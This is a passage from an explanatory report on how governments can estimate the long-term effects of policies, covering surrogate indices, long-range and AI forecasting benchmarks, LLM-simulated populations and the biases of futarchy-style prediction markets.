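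Bernard and colleagues suggest treating an index estimate as a reasonable lower bound on a policy's benefits. This is risky for any one policy, though it may be a sensible rule for a large collection of development programmes. The errors had a standard deviation of about 0.09 around their average. If they followed a bell curve, nearly three in ten estimates would be too high. A policy can also do harm in ways the index doesn't measure, as when a school programme leaves children with less time to sleep.

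The clear advantage of the index is that its estimates are less noisy. Their standard errors, which measure the uncertainty due to chance, were on average 52 per cent of those from the full trials. A person's income after 20 years depends on many chance events unrelated to the programme, and a prediction from early outcomes leaves these out. But a standard error doesn't include the risk that an assumption is false, so a government could easily mistake a precise estimate for a reliable one.

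### Policies that continue or repeat

GAIN helped people for a limited time, but many long-horizon policies continue indefinitely. A pension rule, for example, applies to a worker every year. The standard index can fail in two ways when policies continue or repeat.

Repeated policies in the historical data can distort the estimate. Suppose a training course raises a worker's skill score by one point. Each point adds $100 to earnings this year and $50 next year, so one course is worth $150 over two years. In the past, however, employers sent workers on 0.4 more courses the following year for every extra point of skill, which added another $40 to that year's earnings. An index built from these records would value each point at $190 and overestimate the effect of a single new course by $40.

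In *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments*, Battocchi, Dillon and colleagues (2021) correct this by estimating how much the later courses added to earnings, subtracting that amount from the historical earnings, and building the index from what is left. In the example, this brings the value of a point back to $150. Whether the correction is appropriate depends on the question. If workers who took the new course would also get more courses later, the uncorrected $190 would be the right estimate of its total effect, but the government would also have to count the cost of the extra courses.

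The other problem arises when the new policy continues after the test. Suppose a government tests a subsidy for retirement saving for one year and intends to keep it permanently. The standard index predicts the lasting effect of one year of subsidy, as if the payments then stopped, and leaves out the effects of the next 39 years of payments.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, estimate long-term effects by predicting one period at a time. They use a trial to learn how people's behaviour in one period leads to their behaviour in the next while the policy is still running, and apply that step repeatedly. In two experiments on the social network WeChat, each with more than a million users, the method reduced the average error by 59.8 per cent compared with two simpler forecasts. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from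 Short-Term Experiments* (2023) takes a related approach, using methods from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that estimates the long-run value of a way of acting.

Small errors can build up when a method repeats a step many times. Suppose 95 per cent of an effect survives each year, but researchers estimate 97 per cent. After 40 years, about 13 per cent of the effect would remain, but they would predict 30 per cent. People may also respond differently to the fortieth year of a policy than to the first. Huang and colleagues note that users often try a feature because it is new and then lose interest, while other features become useful only once people are used to them. A short trial may end before either change is visible.

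### What could more capable AI add?

More capable AI could help most with the missing routes. An AI system could read teachers' notes for signs of persistence, or match the school, health and tax records of people who have moved or changed their names. In Honduras, matched records might have shown where each family lived in 2000 and how much schooling the emigrants had. This work would require a lot of private information, which some people would have good reason to withhold.

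AI systems could also reanalyse hundreds of old trials to find out which early measures had predicted long-term outcomes, which would make the proposed library much cheaper to build. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) proposes a method for using past experiments to estimate the long-term effects of new ones. But AI can't recover measurements that nobody made, and few trials have long follow-ups.

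Predicting people's outcomes more accurately doesn't necessarily improve estimates of a policy's effects. Bernard and colleagues found no clear relationship between how accurately the index predicted outcomes and how large its errors were. For example, family wealth might predict a child's earnings very well, but tutoring doesn't change family wealth. A model that made better use of data on family wealth would predict each child's earnings more accurately but be no better at estimating the effect of tutoring. The models in that study were modest by current standards, so a stronger system might do better, especially if it could work out which early changes cause later ones. It would still need evidence about those causes, which more ordinary records wouldn't necessarily provide.

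Historical data cannot guarantee that the link between early and late outcomes will stay the same. To learn how test scores at 11 relate to earnings at 40, researchers need data on people who were 11 at least 29 years ago. If employers now value the tested skills half as much, a standard deviation in scores is worth $1,500 a year instead of $3,000. Tutoring that raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations would then add $300 a year through the scores, but the index would still predict $600. More old records would only make the estimate of the outdated $3,000 more precise. AI may cause such a change if it takes over work that people were paid to do with those skills.

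Researchers could notice some changes sooner by splitting the prediction into stages. They could use data on people now in their twenties to relate scores at 11 to exam results at 18, people in their thirties to relate exam results to earnings at 30, and people in their forties to relate earnings at 30 to earnings at 40. Each stage would use the most recent data available, and an AI system could update all of them every year. But today's ten-year-olds won't turn 40 for another thirty years, and the relationship between earnings at 30 and earnings at 40 may have changed again by then.

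Expanding a policy to everyone can also break the link between test scores and later jobs. If 1,000 children have tutoring, they may get better jobs partly by overtaking other applicants. If every child in the country has it, everyone's scores rise together and that part of the gain disappears. A small trial therefore can't measure the full effect of a national programme, even when the index perfectly predicts later outcomes for the children in the trial. People may also change their behaviour once they know that a policy is permanent.

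The clickbait problem would get worse if an AI system used the index to choose policies as well as to evaluate them. A system that searched thousands of school programmes for the largest predicted gain in earnings would probably find some that raised test scores and little else. The old link between scores and earnings came from schools that had not been selected this way. A government could guard against this by keeping some early measures out of the search and using them to check the chosen programme. It could also continue to follow the children in case both sets of measures were wrong.

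The index needs an early effect to start from, but a national pension reform has no comparison group, so researchers can't measure even its first-year effect in a trial. An index would suit the reminder letter described earlier much better, since a year of extra saving might help to predict wealth at retirement. For the reform, researchers would have to forecast both its early effects and whether the relationships in today's data will still hold in the 2070s.

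## How far ahead can people and AI systems forecast?

Judging a pension reform before the 2070s requires forecasts of wages, lifespans and the demand for older workers. Some people forecast measurably better than others over a few months, and as of late 2026 the best AI systems do about as well as those people. There is much less evidence about forecasts over decades, and nearly all of it concerns humans.

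### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. Each forecast is a probability between 0 and 1, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the squared difference between the two, averaged over all forecasts, so a lower score is better.

For example, a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that inflation will exceed 2.5 per cent next year and a 30 per cent chance that the government will raise the pension age. Inflation does exceed 2.5 per cent, but the government leaves the pension age alone. The first forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for an average of 0.065. Someone who said 50 per cent every time would score 0.25.

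Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 by reporting 70 per cent, and a worse score of 0.30 by reporting 100 per cent.

A low score doesn't prove skill, however. If only 2 of 100 countries will have a coup next year, anyone can score 0.02 by giving every country a probability of zero. A score is therefore informative only when compared with the scores of other forecasters, or of a simple rule, on equally hard questions.

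### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, such as a secession from Sudan or a new border between Russia and Ukraine. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

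India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea followed in 2006. Nine of the 40 possible border changes happened. The table compares the Brier scores of specialists, who had worked or written on the topic, with those of highly educated generalists and two simple rules. One rule gives every event a probability of zero, and the other gives every event the frequency with which such events actually happened, which nobody could have known at the time.

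| Topic and horizon | Always zero | Correct frequency | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear, 5 years** | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| **Nuclear, 10 years** | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| **Nuclear, 25 years** | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| **Borders, 5 years** | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| **Borders, 10 years** | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| **Borders, 25 years** | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

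In their 25-year forecasts, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the events that happened and 9 per cent to those that didn't, while the generalists gave 52 and 13 per cent. Expertise brought no advantage on borders, where the specialists gave 37 per cent to the changes that happened and the generalists gave 41 per cent. Accuracy also fell faster on borders, with the Brier score rising by about 0.005 a year, compared with 0.002 on nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues discuss a plausible reason, which is that the engineering needed for a bomb is much better understood than the politics of border changes.

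This is limited evidence that people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. The nuclear result depends on a few dozen people's judgments about three countries, and Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. On the other hand, the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so more careful work might have produced better scores.

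One event could also have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave, on average, a 5 per cent probability that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years, while the other forecasters gave 13 per cent. None was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been used, they would have scored worse, with 0.85 against the others' 0.73. We can't tell from those ten years whether the specialists understood the risk better or were lucky.

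Many forecasters also had trouble judging how risk adds up over time. If an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening in any five-year period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens within 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. People who started with a forecast of 10 per cent or more usually raised it by less than this formula implies. Software could easily correct the arithmetic, but somebody still has to judge whether the risk stays constant, as the formula assumes. Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years.

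### Why most old forecasts can't be scored

People have been making long-range forecasts for a long time, so there might seem to be plenty of other evidence. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, which came out before the 25-year results, Luke Muehlhauser looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found little to learn from. (Tetlock and colleagues say that their own study might not exist without Muehlhauser's prodding.)

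Many of the old forecasts were too vague. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast was that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over by 2000, but the two sources researchers found for the true figure gave different numbers, and one counted only people aged 15 or over.

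A forecast that is easy to check may still be impossible to score. In 1980, for example, forecasters predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, but a Brier score requires a probability, and few long-range forecasters gave one. Most also didn't record what a simple method, such as extending the trend, would have predicted, so nobody can tell how hard their questions were. Muehlhauser adds that forecasters often had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their answers. Studies that found one method beat another were rarely designed to show why.

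A government could avoid most of these problems by publishing a probability, a date, a data source and a simple forecast for comparison with each new policy. This would cost very little, but the first 25-year forecasts could not be scored until the 2050s.

### AI systems against the best human forecasters

Over shorter periods, superforecasters are the standard of comparison. These are people with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

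The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on yes-or-no questions. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute announced its results in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, uses several language models to search for evidence and make forecasts, and another to produce the final answer.

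The evidence for parity is that the institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the best systems and the superforecasters. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 per cent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were 14 to 16 per cent. These results don't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, but the institute says that the overlapping 95 per cent intervals fit parity better than an AI lead.

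In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated such intervals for the market questions. The Brier score of Cassi's system was 0.022 better than that of the market price (interval 0.006 to 0.040). The superforecasters' score was 0.017 better than the market price's (interval 0.002 to 0.035).

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares professional forecasters with AI systems on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In summer 2026, professionals still took the top four individual places, and a team of all 274 AI systems finished 12.08 points behind the professionals.

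AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open competition. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, likens such tournaments to exhibition matches.

### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. Like the AI companies, it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections can be checked. It points out in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving since then and answered different questions. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, although research has found that teams do better, and they barely updated their answers.

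The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. Metaculus largely avoids the problem of aging forecasts because its professionals and AI systems compete in the same season. In its reply, Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus as evidence for its side, but that lead had nearly disappeared by the summer round.

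A reader's comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* notes that the human benchmark is the median forecast of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the forecast of any one member. A single AI system that matches the benchmark has therefore outperformed a typical superforecaster. This is less impressive for a system like Cassi's, though, because it combines several models and so is a small crowd itself.

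Good Judgment's other main objection is that ForecastBench supplies a market price with each market question, so an AI system could score well by copying it. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market data. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

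Dominus shows that AI models forecast market questions much better when they are given the market price. ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index where higher is better and always forecasting 50 per cent earns 50 points. Its basic models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored about 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with a price about ten days more recent than the one supplied. Of these sets, 442 were significantly less accurate than the newer price, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests.

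But the superforecasters saw the supplied prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning, so the comparison between people and AI systems is fairer than the objection suggests. The objection matters more for long-horizon policy, because there is no active market in the cost of pensions in 2075. The basic models' score of 51.5 shows how accuracy can suffer without a price, although better systems that search for their own evidence may lose much less.

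ForecastBench also leaves out some of what a government would need. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the company's clients usually want a range of possible outcomes with reasons, and that no benchmark tests whether a forecaster can work out which questions to ask.

Based on these comparisons, AI systems are probably about as accurate as human forecasters on short-term questions. AI forecasts are useful even if they never become more accurate than human ones, because they are much cheaper. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. A ministry could ask for thousands of forecasts about the next stage of a policy and update them every month.

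### From months to decades

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within months. The Metaculus Cup lasts four months. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the first superforecasters, were about events one to six months away. Cassi's leading entry on ForecastBench is dated 10 May 2026, so its oldest forecasts were less than ten weeks old when the institute announced parity.

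A forecaster who is excellent over months can be poor over decades, because errors too small to detect in a short test can become large in a long one. Suppose the true chance that a government abolishes a pension rule is 2 per cent a year. One forecaster knows this, and another thinks the chance is 1 per cent. Over three months, they forecast about 0.5 and 0.25 per cent, and the second forecaster's Brier score is worse by an average of six millionths, which is too small for any tournament to detect. Over 40 years, they forecast 55 and 33 per cent, and the average difference in score is 0.05, as large as the nuclear specialists' whole score at 25 years.

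Short-term forecasts also require different knowledge from long-term ones. Someone forecasting next month's employment rate can start from this month's and read the news. Over 40 years, the news matters less than slow changes in health, technology and politics. Developers can adjust an AI system after each forecasting tournament, but the results of 40-year forecasts arrive too late to help them improve the next ones.

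There is some evidence that forecasting skill carries over from short-range to longer-range questions. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy declines more slowly for forecasters who do well in the early years. But the early period in their study was five years, which is much longer than a forecasting tournament, and the pattern comes from comparing only two topics.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked FutureSearch's AI system for the chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. The system read 212 sources and gave a figure of 7 per cent, which took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8 per cent and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. The agreement is encouraging, but all three may have relied on similar evidence and made the same mistake, and nobody can score the forecasts until 2040.

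Researchers could get an answer sooner by training an AI system only on text from before, say, 1990 and asking it about the following 25 years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes roughly this test as the ideal experiment. Researchers would have to keep every trace of later events out of the training text, since even one mislabelled article could give away an answer. The system would also have much less text to learn from than a modern one. Researchers would still have only one history to test it on, so a single surprise, such as a world war, could spoil hundreds of forecasts.

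According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it then did. Even with good forecasting, events given a 5 per cent chance sometimes happen, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the method is flawed. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which works poorly when the pace of change is rising. This is a serious weakness for pension policy, because AI may determine how much work there is for people in their late sixties.

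Better AI may not make it possible to forecast much further ahead. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit of what anyone can know about them. Parity between AI systems and trained humans is consistent with this prediction. If AI systems pulled well ahead over the next few years, the prediction would be wrong about short-term questions, but the limit for 40-year questions would still be unknown.

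### What will happen and what a policy would change

Choosing a policy requires a different kind of forecast from the ones in these tournaments. An ordinary forecast gives the chance that most 67-year-olds will have jobs in 2045. A conditional forecast gives that chance if the government raises the pension age. The government needs a causal forecast, which estimates how much raising the age would change that chance.

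Conditional and causal forecasts can differ a lot. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be strong or weak. In a strong economy, the government has an 80 per cent chance of raising the pension age, and there is a 70 per cent chance that most 67-year-olds have jobs. In a weak economy, the figures are 20 and 30 per cent. Suppose also that raising the age has no effect on jobs. If the government raises the age, there is an 80 per cent chance that the economy is strong, so the chance that most 67-year-olds have jobs is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance is 38 per cent. Both conditional forecasts are accurate, but anyone who took the 24-point gap between them as the policy's effect would be wrong. Conditional prediction markets, which cancel all trades if the government doesn't adopt the policy, can mislead in the same way.

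A forecaster can correct this by making separate forecasts for strong and weak economies, which in this example would show no effect. Real policies have many such background causes. Ten causes, each present or absent, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for an AI system. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company already does something similar, although nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if an important cause is missing from the list, as the surrogate index does when an important early outcome is missing.

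AI systems may also be worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. They did significantly worse on them in a Forecasting Research Institute test in about late 2025. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten in November 2026 that they expected AI to improve gradually but thought it was still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is working on a new test.

Causal forecasts are much harder to score. Researchers can check an ordinary forecast once the outcome is known, and a conditional one if the government adopts the policy. But a causal forecast also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. The institute's experts are therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on from the same point many times to measure the decision's effect. They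 can then check whether an AI system that predicts the game's outcomes well also predicts what the decision changed. However, the game's rules are fixed, whereas a real pension reform can lead people to change the rules.

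## Can simulations or prediction markets show what an untried policy would do?

Some policies are so new that a government has no trial to follow up and no similar policy to learn from. It then has to forecast such a policy's effects in another way, such as by simulating the people affected or by letting people bet on the results.

### A tax policy learned in a model economy

The software company Salesforce made an early attempt to design policy by simulation. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates four or ten agents that gather wood and stone, trade them, and earn income by building houses. The agents differ in building skill, and work lowers their utility. A planner sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years and shares the revenue equally among the agents.

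The agents and the planner learn by trial and error over many runs. Each agent is rewarded for increasing its own well-being, while the planner is rewarded for increasing a measure of social welfare. Learning is unstable because the agents' behaviour and the tax rates keep changing in response to each other. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the agents under random tax rates before the planner began to optimise.

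They compared the planner's taxes with a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which assumes that one worker's response to a tax doesn't affect other workers. In a simple economy where this was true, the planner's rates almost matched the formula's. In the trading economy with four agents, the planner beat the formula by 8 per cent on a measure of welfare that favours the poor and by 12 per cent on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent.

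The formula did worse because the agents affected one another. When the tax on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. Prices for both fell, and the poorest agents earned less even though they didn't pay that tax. High earners also learned to cut their tax bills by moving income from one year to another, which nobody had programmed them to do.

Zheng and colleagues say the results are not ready for use in real policy. They also couldn't give an intuitive explanation of the planner's tax rates, which were highest on middle incomes. A finance minister would struggle to defend such a tax to the people paying it.

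### The Lucas critique

Economists often predict a policy's effects from patterns in past data. The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is that these patterns may no longer hold once the policy changes, because people change their behaviour in response. For example, records might show that households save 10 per cent of their income. If the government used that figure to predict how poor pensioners would be after a pension cut, it would probably predict too much poverty. Households saved 10 per cent because they expected the full pension, and many would save more once they knew about the cut.

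Zheng and colleagues argue that the critique doesn't apply to the AI Economist because its agents relearn their behaviour whenever taxes change. Their argument holds only for responses the model allows. The agents can work less or move income between years, but they can't emigrate, work for cash or campaign against the planner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a similar point and adds that the ranking of the tax systems depends on the chosen measure of welfare.

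The designers also decide how much the agents dislike work, and that stays fixed. But a higher pension age might gradually change what people consider a normal retirement age, and therefore how much they mind working at 67. To simulate this, the designers would have to know how such attitudes change, which is part of what the government wants to find out.

### Simulated people

Agents based on language models can respond in more ways, because they have learned from a vast amount of writing about what people do. To simulate a population, researchers give a model a description of each person, perhaps from a survey or an interview, and ask it to answer as that person would. They do this with and without the policy, and estimate its effect as the difference between the average answers. Researchers call a simulation of a particular real person a digital twin.

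In an early study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. But predicted effects can correlate highly with real ones and still be the wrong size. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, predictions of 3, 6 and 9 points correlate perfectly with the real effects but are three times too large.

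Realistic answers don't guarantee accurate effects either. Suppose a message raises average support from 60 to 62 in real people and from 58 to 68 in simulated ones. Both simulated averages look reasonable, but the estimated effect is 10 points instead of 2.

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) found that this happens in practice. They used three small language models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on 11 ways of encouraging concern about climate change. On a scale of 0 to 100, the language models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, slightly worse than the 23 to 24 points for simple statistical models fitted to human data. But the language models' estimates of how well the 11 methods worked were off by about 9 points, twice the error of the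 statistical models.

When Li and Ji showed the language models examples of answers from similar people, individual answers became more realistic overall, but the estimated effects got worse in eight of nine comparisons. In the worst case, the error for environmental action rose from 8 to 44 points. A government testing a new policy could easily choose the wrong method, because it could compare simulated answers with real ones but would have no real effect to compare with the estimate.

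The errors were largest for what people did, as opposed to what they believed. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated with environmental action at only 0.11. In one model's simulated answers the correlation was 0.39, so the model seems to have overstated how much people act on their beliefs. The same mistake would be serious in a simulation of pension policy, since many people agree that they should save more and then don't.

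These models were small and are now old, so current ones may do better. Training on data from experiments also helps. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Its predictions for new studies matched the spread of human answers 36 per cent better. Li and Ji's results suggest that the model's estimates of effects need a separate test.

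In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), digital twins' answers about trust in health care clustered near the middle of the scale, while real people's were more spread out. This narrow spread matters for policies whose results depend on unusual people, such as the minority who would stop work early whatever the pension age. Twins' errors may also be hard to predict. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that people asked to predict the results of five experiments were more accurate about humans than about those humans' digital twins.

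For now, simulated people are probably most useful alongside real ones, as van Loon and Kanopka argue in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*. They don't fully escape the Lucas critique, because a language model can react to an untried policy but learned how people react from text written under older ones. In most of these tests, each simulated person also answered alone, whereas real people would watch what their neighbours and employers did.

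### Forecasting trials before their results

Instead of simulating people, researchers can also ask a language model directly how large an effect will be. They can check the forecast against a randomised trial, provided the model makes it before the trial's results come out.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave AI models the published plans of 36 studies, 34 of them randomised. The studies' results first appeared in 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models answered 1,459 questions about the effects without searching the web.

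OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered the 862 questions from the 21 most recent studies, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. The table gives the model's average squared error and those of two simple rules. The second column covers the questions for which Vivalt could subtract the error due to chance in the studies.

| Forecast | Squared error | Squared error without chance |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 0.021 | 0.015 |
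| **Average effect in the other studies** | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| **No effect** | 0.040 | 0.038 |

The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges that were supposed to contain the result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models, they did so between 75 and 83 per cent of the time. Errors were larger when the ranges were wider, so a government could use the ranges to decide which policies most need a trial.

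This is the best evidence so far that AI can forecast the effects of policies, and such forecasts, unlike a surrogate index, require no early results. But most of these policies were suitable for a trial, and their effects appeared soon enough to measure. Plans with longer descriptions were generally easier to forecast, and Vivalt notes that well-documented studies may be the easiest kind. Even a perfect forecast of a small trial can miss much of what a national reform would change.

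### Betting on policies

Prediction markets don't need a model of how people behave, because anyone who thinks the current forecast is wrong can bet against it. The economist Robin Hanson proposes in *Futarchy* that governments use them to choose policies. Voters would elect representatives, who would define a measure of national welfare that could include health, leisure and the environment as well as income. Traders would then bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure, and any proposal would become law if market prices clearly implied that it would raise the measure.

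Hanson argues that betting rewards people who know something and drives out those who don't, since they lose money. In his examples, the market in orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts, and a betting market beat Hewlett Packard's own forecasts of printer sales. AI systems could make futarchy more practical by trading in thousands of policy markets that few people would have time to study.

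Futarchy uses two conditional prediction markets for each proposal, one for what happens if the government adopts it and one for what happens if it doesn't. Ethereum (2014), the blockchain project, gives the example of a bank bailout. Each token pays $1 for every trillion dollars of national output in ten years. The "yes" token trades at $24.94 and the "no" token at $26.20, so the government doesn't bail out the banks. Everyone who traded "yes" tokens gets their money back. If output turns out to be $27 trillion, someone who bought a "no" token for $26.20 receives $27, for a profit of 80 cents.

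### How a market can favour a harmful policy

These prices are conditional forecasts, but the government needs causal ones. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and officials know which are coming but traders don't. Suppose also that the policy does harm in both cases, but officials are much more likely to adopt it in good times.

| | Good times | Bad times |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome without the policy** | 100 | 60 |
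| **Outcome with the policy** | 95 | 55 |
| **Chance that officials adopt it** | 90% | 10% |

If officials adopt the policy, there is a 90 per cent chance that times are good, so the contract with the policy is worth 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 55 = 91. If they don't, there is only a 10 per cent chance, so the other contract is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60 = 64. The policy seems to add 27 but actually subtracts 5. The 32-point gap arises because adoption is a sign that times are good.

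Better traders wouldn't correct this. The policy's true average outcome is 75, but anyone who sold the contract at 75 would lose an average of 16 when the policy went ahead. An AI system that forecast perfectly from public information would also price it at 91.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* illustrates the problem with a proposal for a giant, half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. A country would build it only if its people felt rich, so traders would expect prosperity if it were built. The same bias can make a good policy look harmful. If a rescue package raised the outcome by 5 in both good and bad times, but officials adopted it 10 per cent of the time in good times and 90 per cent in bad, the market would price the outcome at 69 with the package and 96 without it.

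### Letting the market decide

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson accepts that this bias exists but considers it rare and avoidable. It arises when officials decide using information that isn't in the prices. Hanson would therefore let officials trade on what they know, or let market prices determine the decision at a time announced in advance. If the decision in the example above depended only on prices, adopting the policy would reveal nothing about the times. The contracts would trade at 75 and 80, and the government would correctly reject the policy.

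In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson discusses an experiment that shows why timing matters. Traders bet on whether each of two coins would land heads. The organiser would flip the coin with the higher price and cancel bets on the other. Coin A had a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. Coin B was a trick coin, with a 59 per cent chance of being the kind that always landed heads and a 41 per cent chance of being the kind that always landed tails. Traders knew they would learn which kind it was a day before the market closed. They priced B far above A from early on, because bets on B would count only if it was the kind that always landed heads. But by the close, the prices reflected the coins' real chances.

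*Futarchy is parasitic* replies that a market can create this bias without any officials. If traders believe that bulls go ahead only in good times, they will pay more for the "bull" contract, which makes the bull more likely to go ahead when traders are optimistic. This is a danger while people are still trading. But if the final prices are public and determine the decision, people learn nothing new from the decision itself. Hanson's fix then depends on everyone with relevant information having traded by the deadline, but ministers may be unwilling or forbidden to bet on their own policies.

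*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that traders may also have a reason to misreport if the government always picks the option with the best price. Suppose policy A is correctly priced at 80. Policy B is priced at 50, but one trader knows it is worth 70. The market pays traders for reducing the squared error of its forecast. If the trader honestly moves B's price to 70, the government picks A and cancels the bets on B, so the trader earns nothing. If the trader moves it to 81, the government picks B. The outcome is 70, so the squared error has fallen from 20² = 400 to 11² = 121, and the trader profits from making the government choose the worse policy.

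### Leaving some decisions to chance

Random decisions can solve both problems, because the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on conditions at the time and every option has a chance of being chosen. But a little randomness doesn't help much if bets also count when officials decide in the usual way. If 5 per cent of decisions in the first example were made by coin toss, the prices would be 90.2 and 64.8, and the market would still favour the harmful policy. It would favour the right option only if more than 84 per cent of decisions were made by coin toss.

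A better design pays out only when the coin makes the decision, and refunds all other bets. Prices would then be correct, at 75 and 80. However, most bets would be refunded, so traders would have little reason to do research. *Replication Markets* (2020), which concerns bets on whether scientific findings will hold up, suggests increasing the payouts to compensate. If 5 per cent of bets count, winners would receive 20 times as much, but traders would also have to be able to cover losses 20 times as large.

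The government would also have to follow the coin toss, even when it meant adopting a policy it expected to do harm. This may be acceptable for the wording of a reminder letter, but few governments would raise the pension age because of a coin toss. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting 5 per cent of the proposals that the market approves, since skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. These rejections give an unbiased estimate of what happens without the policy, but the estimate of what happens with it may still be biased.

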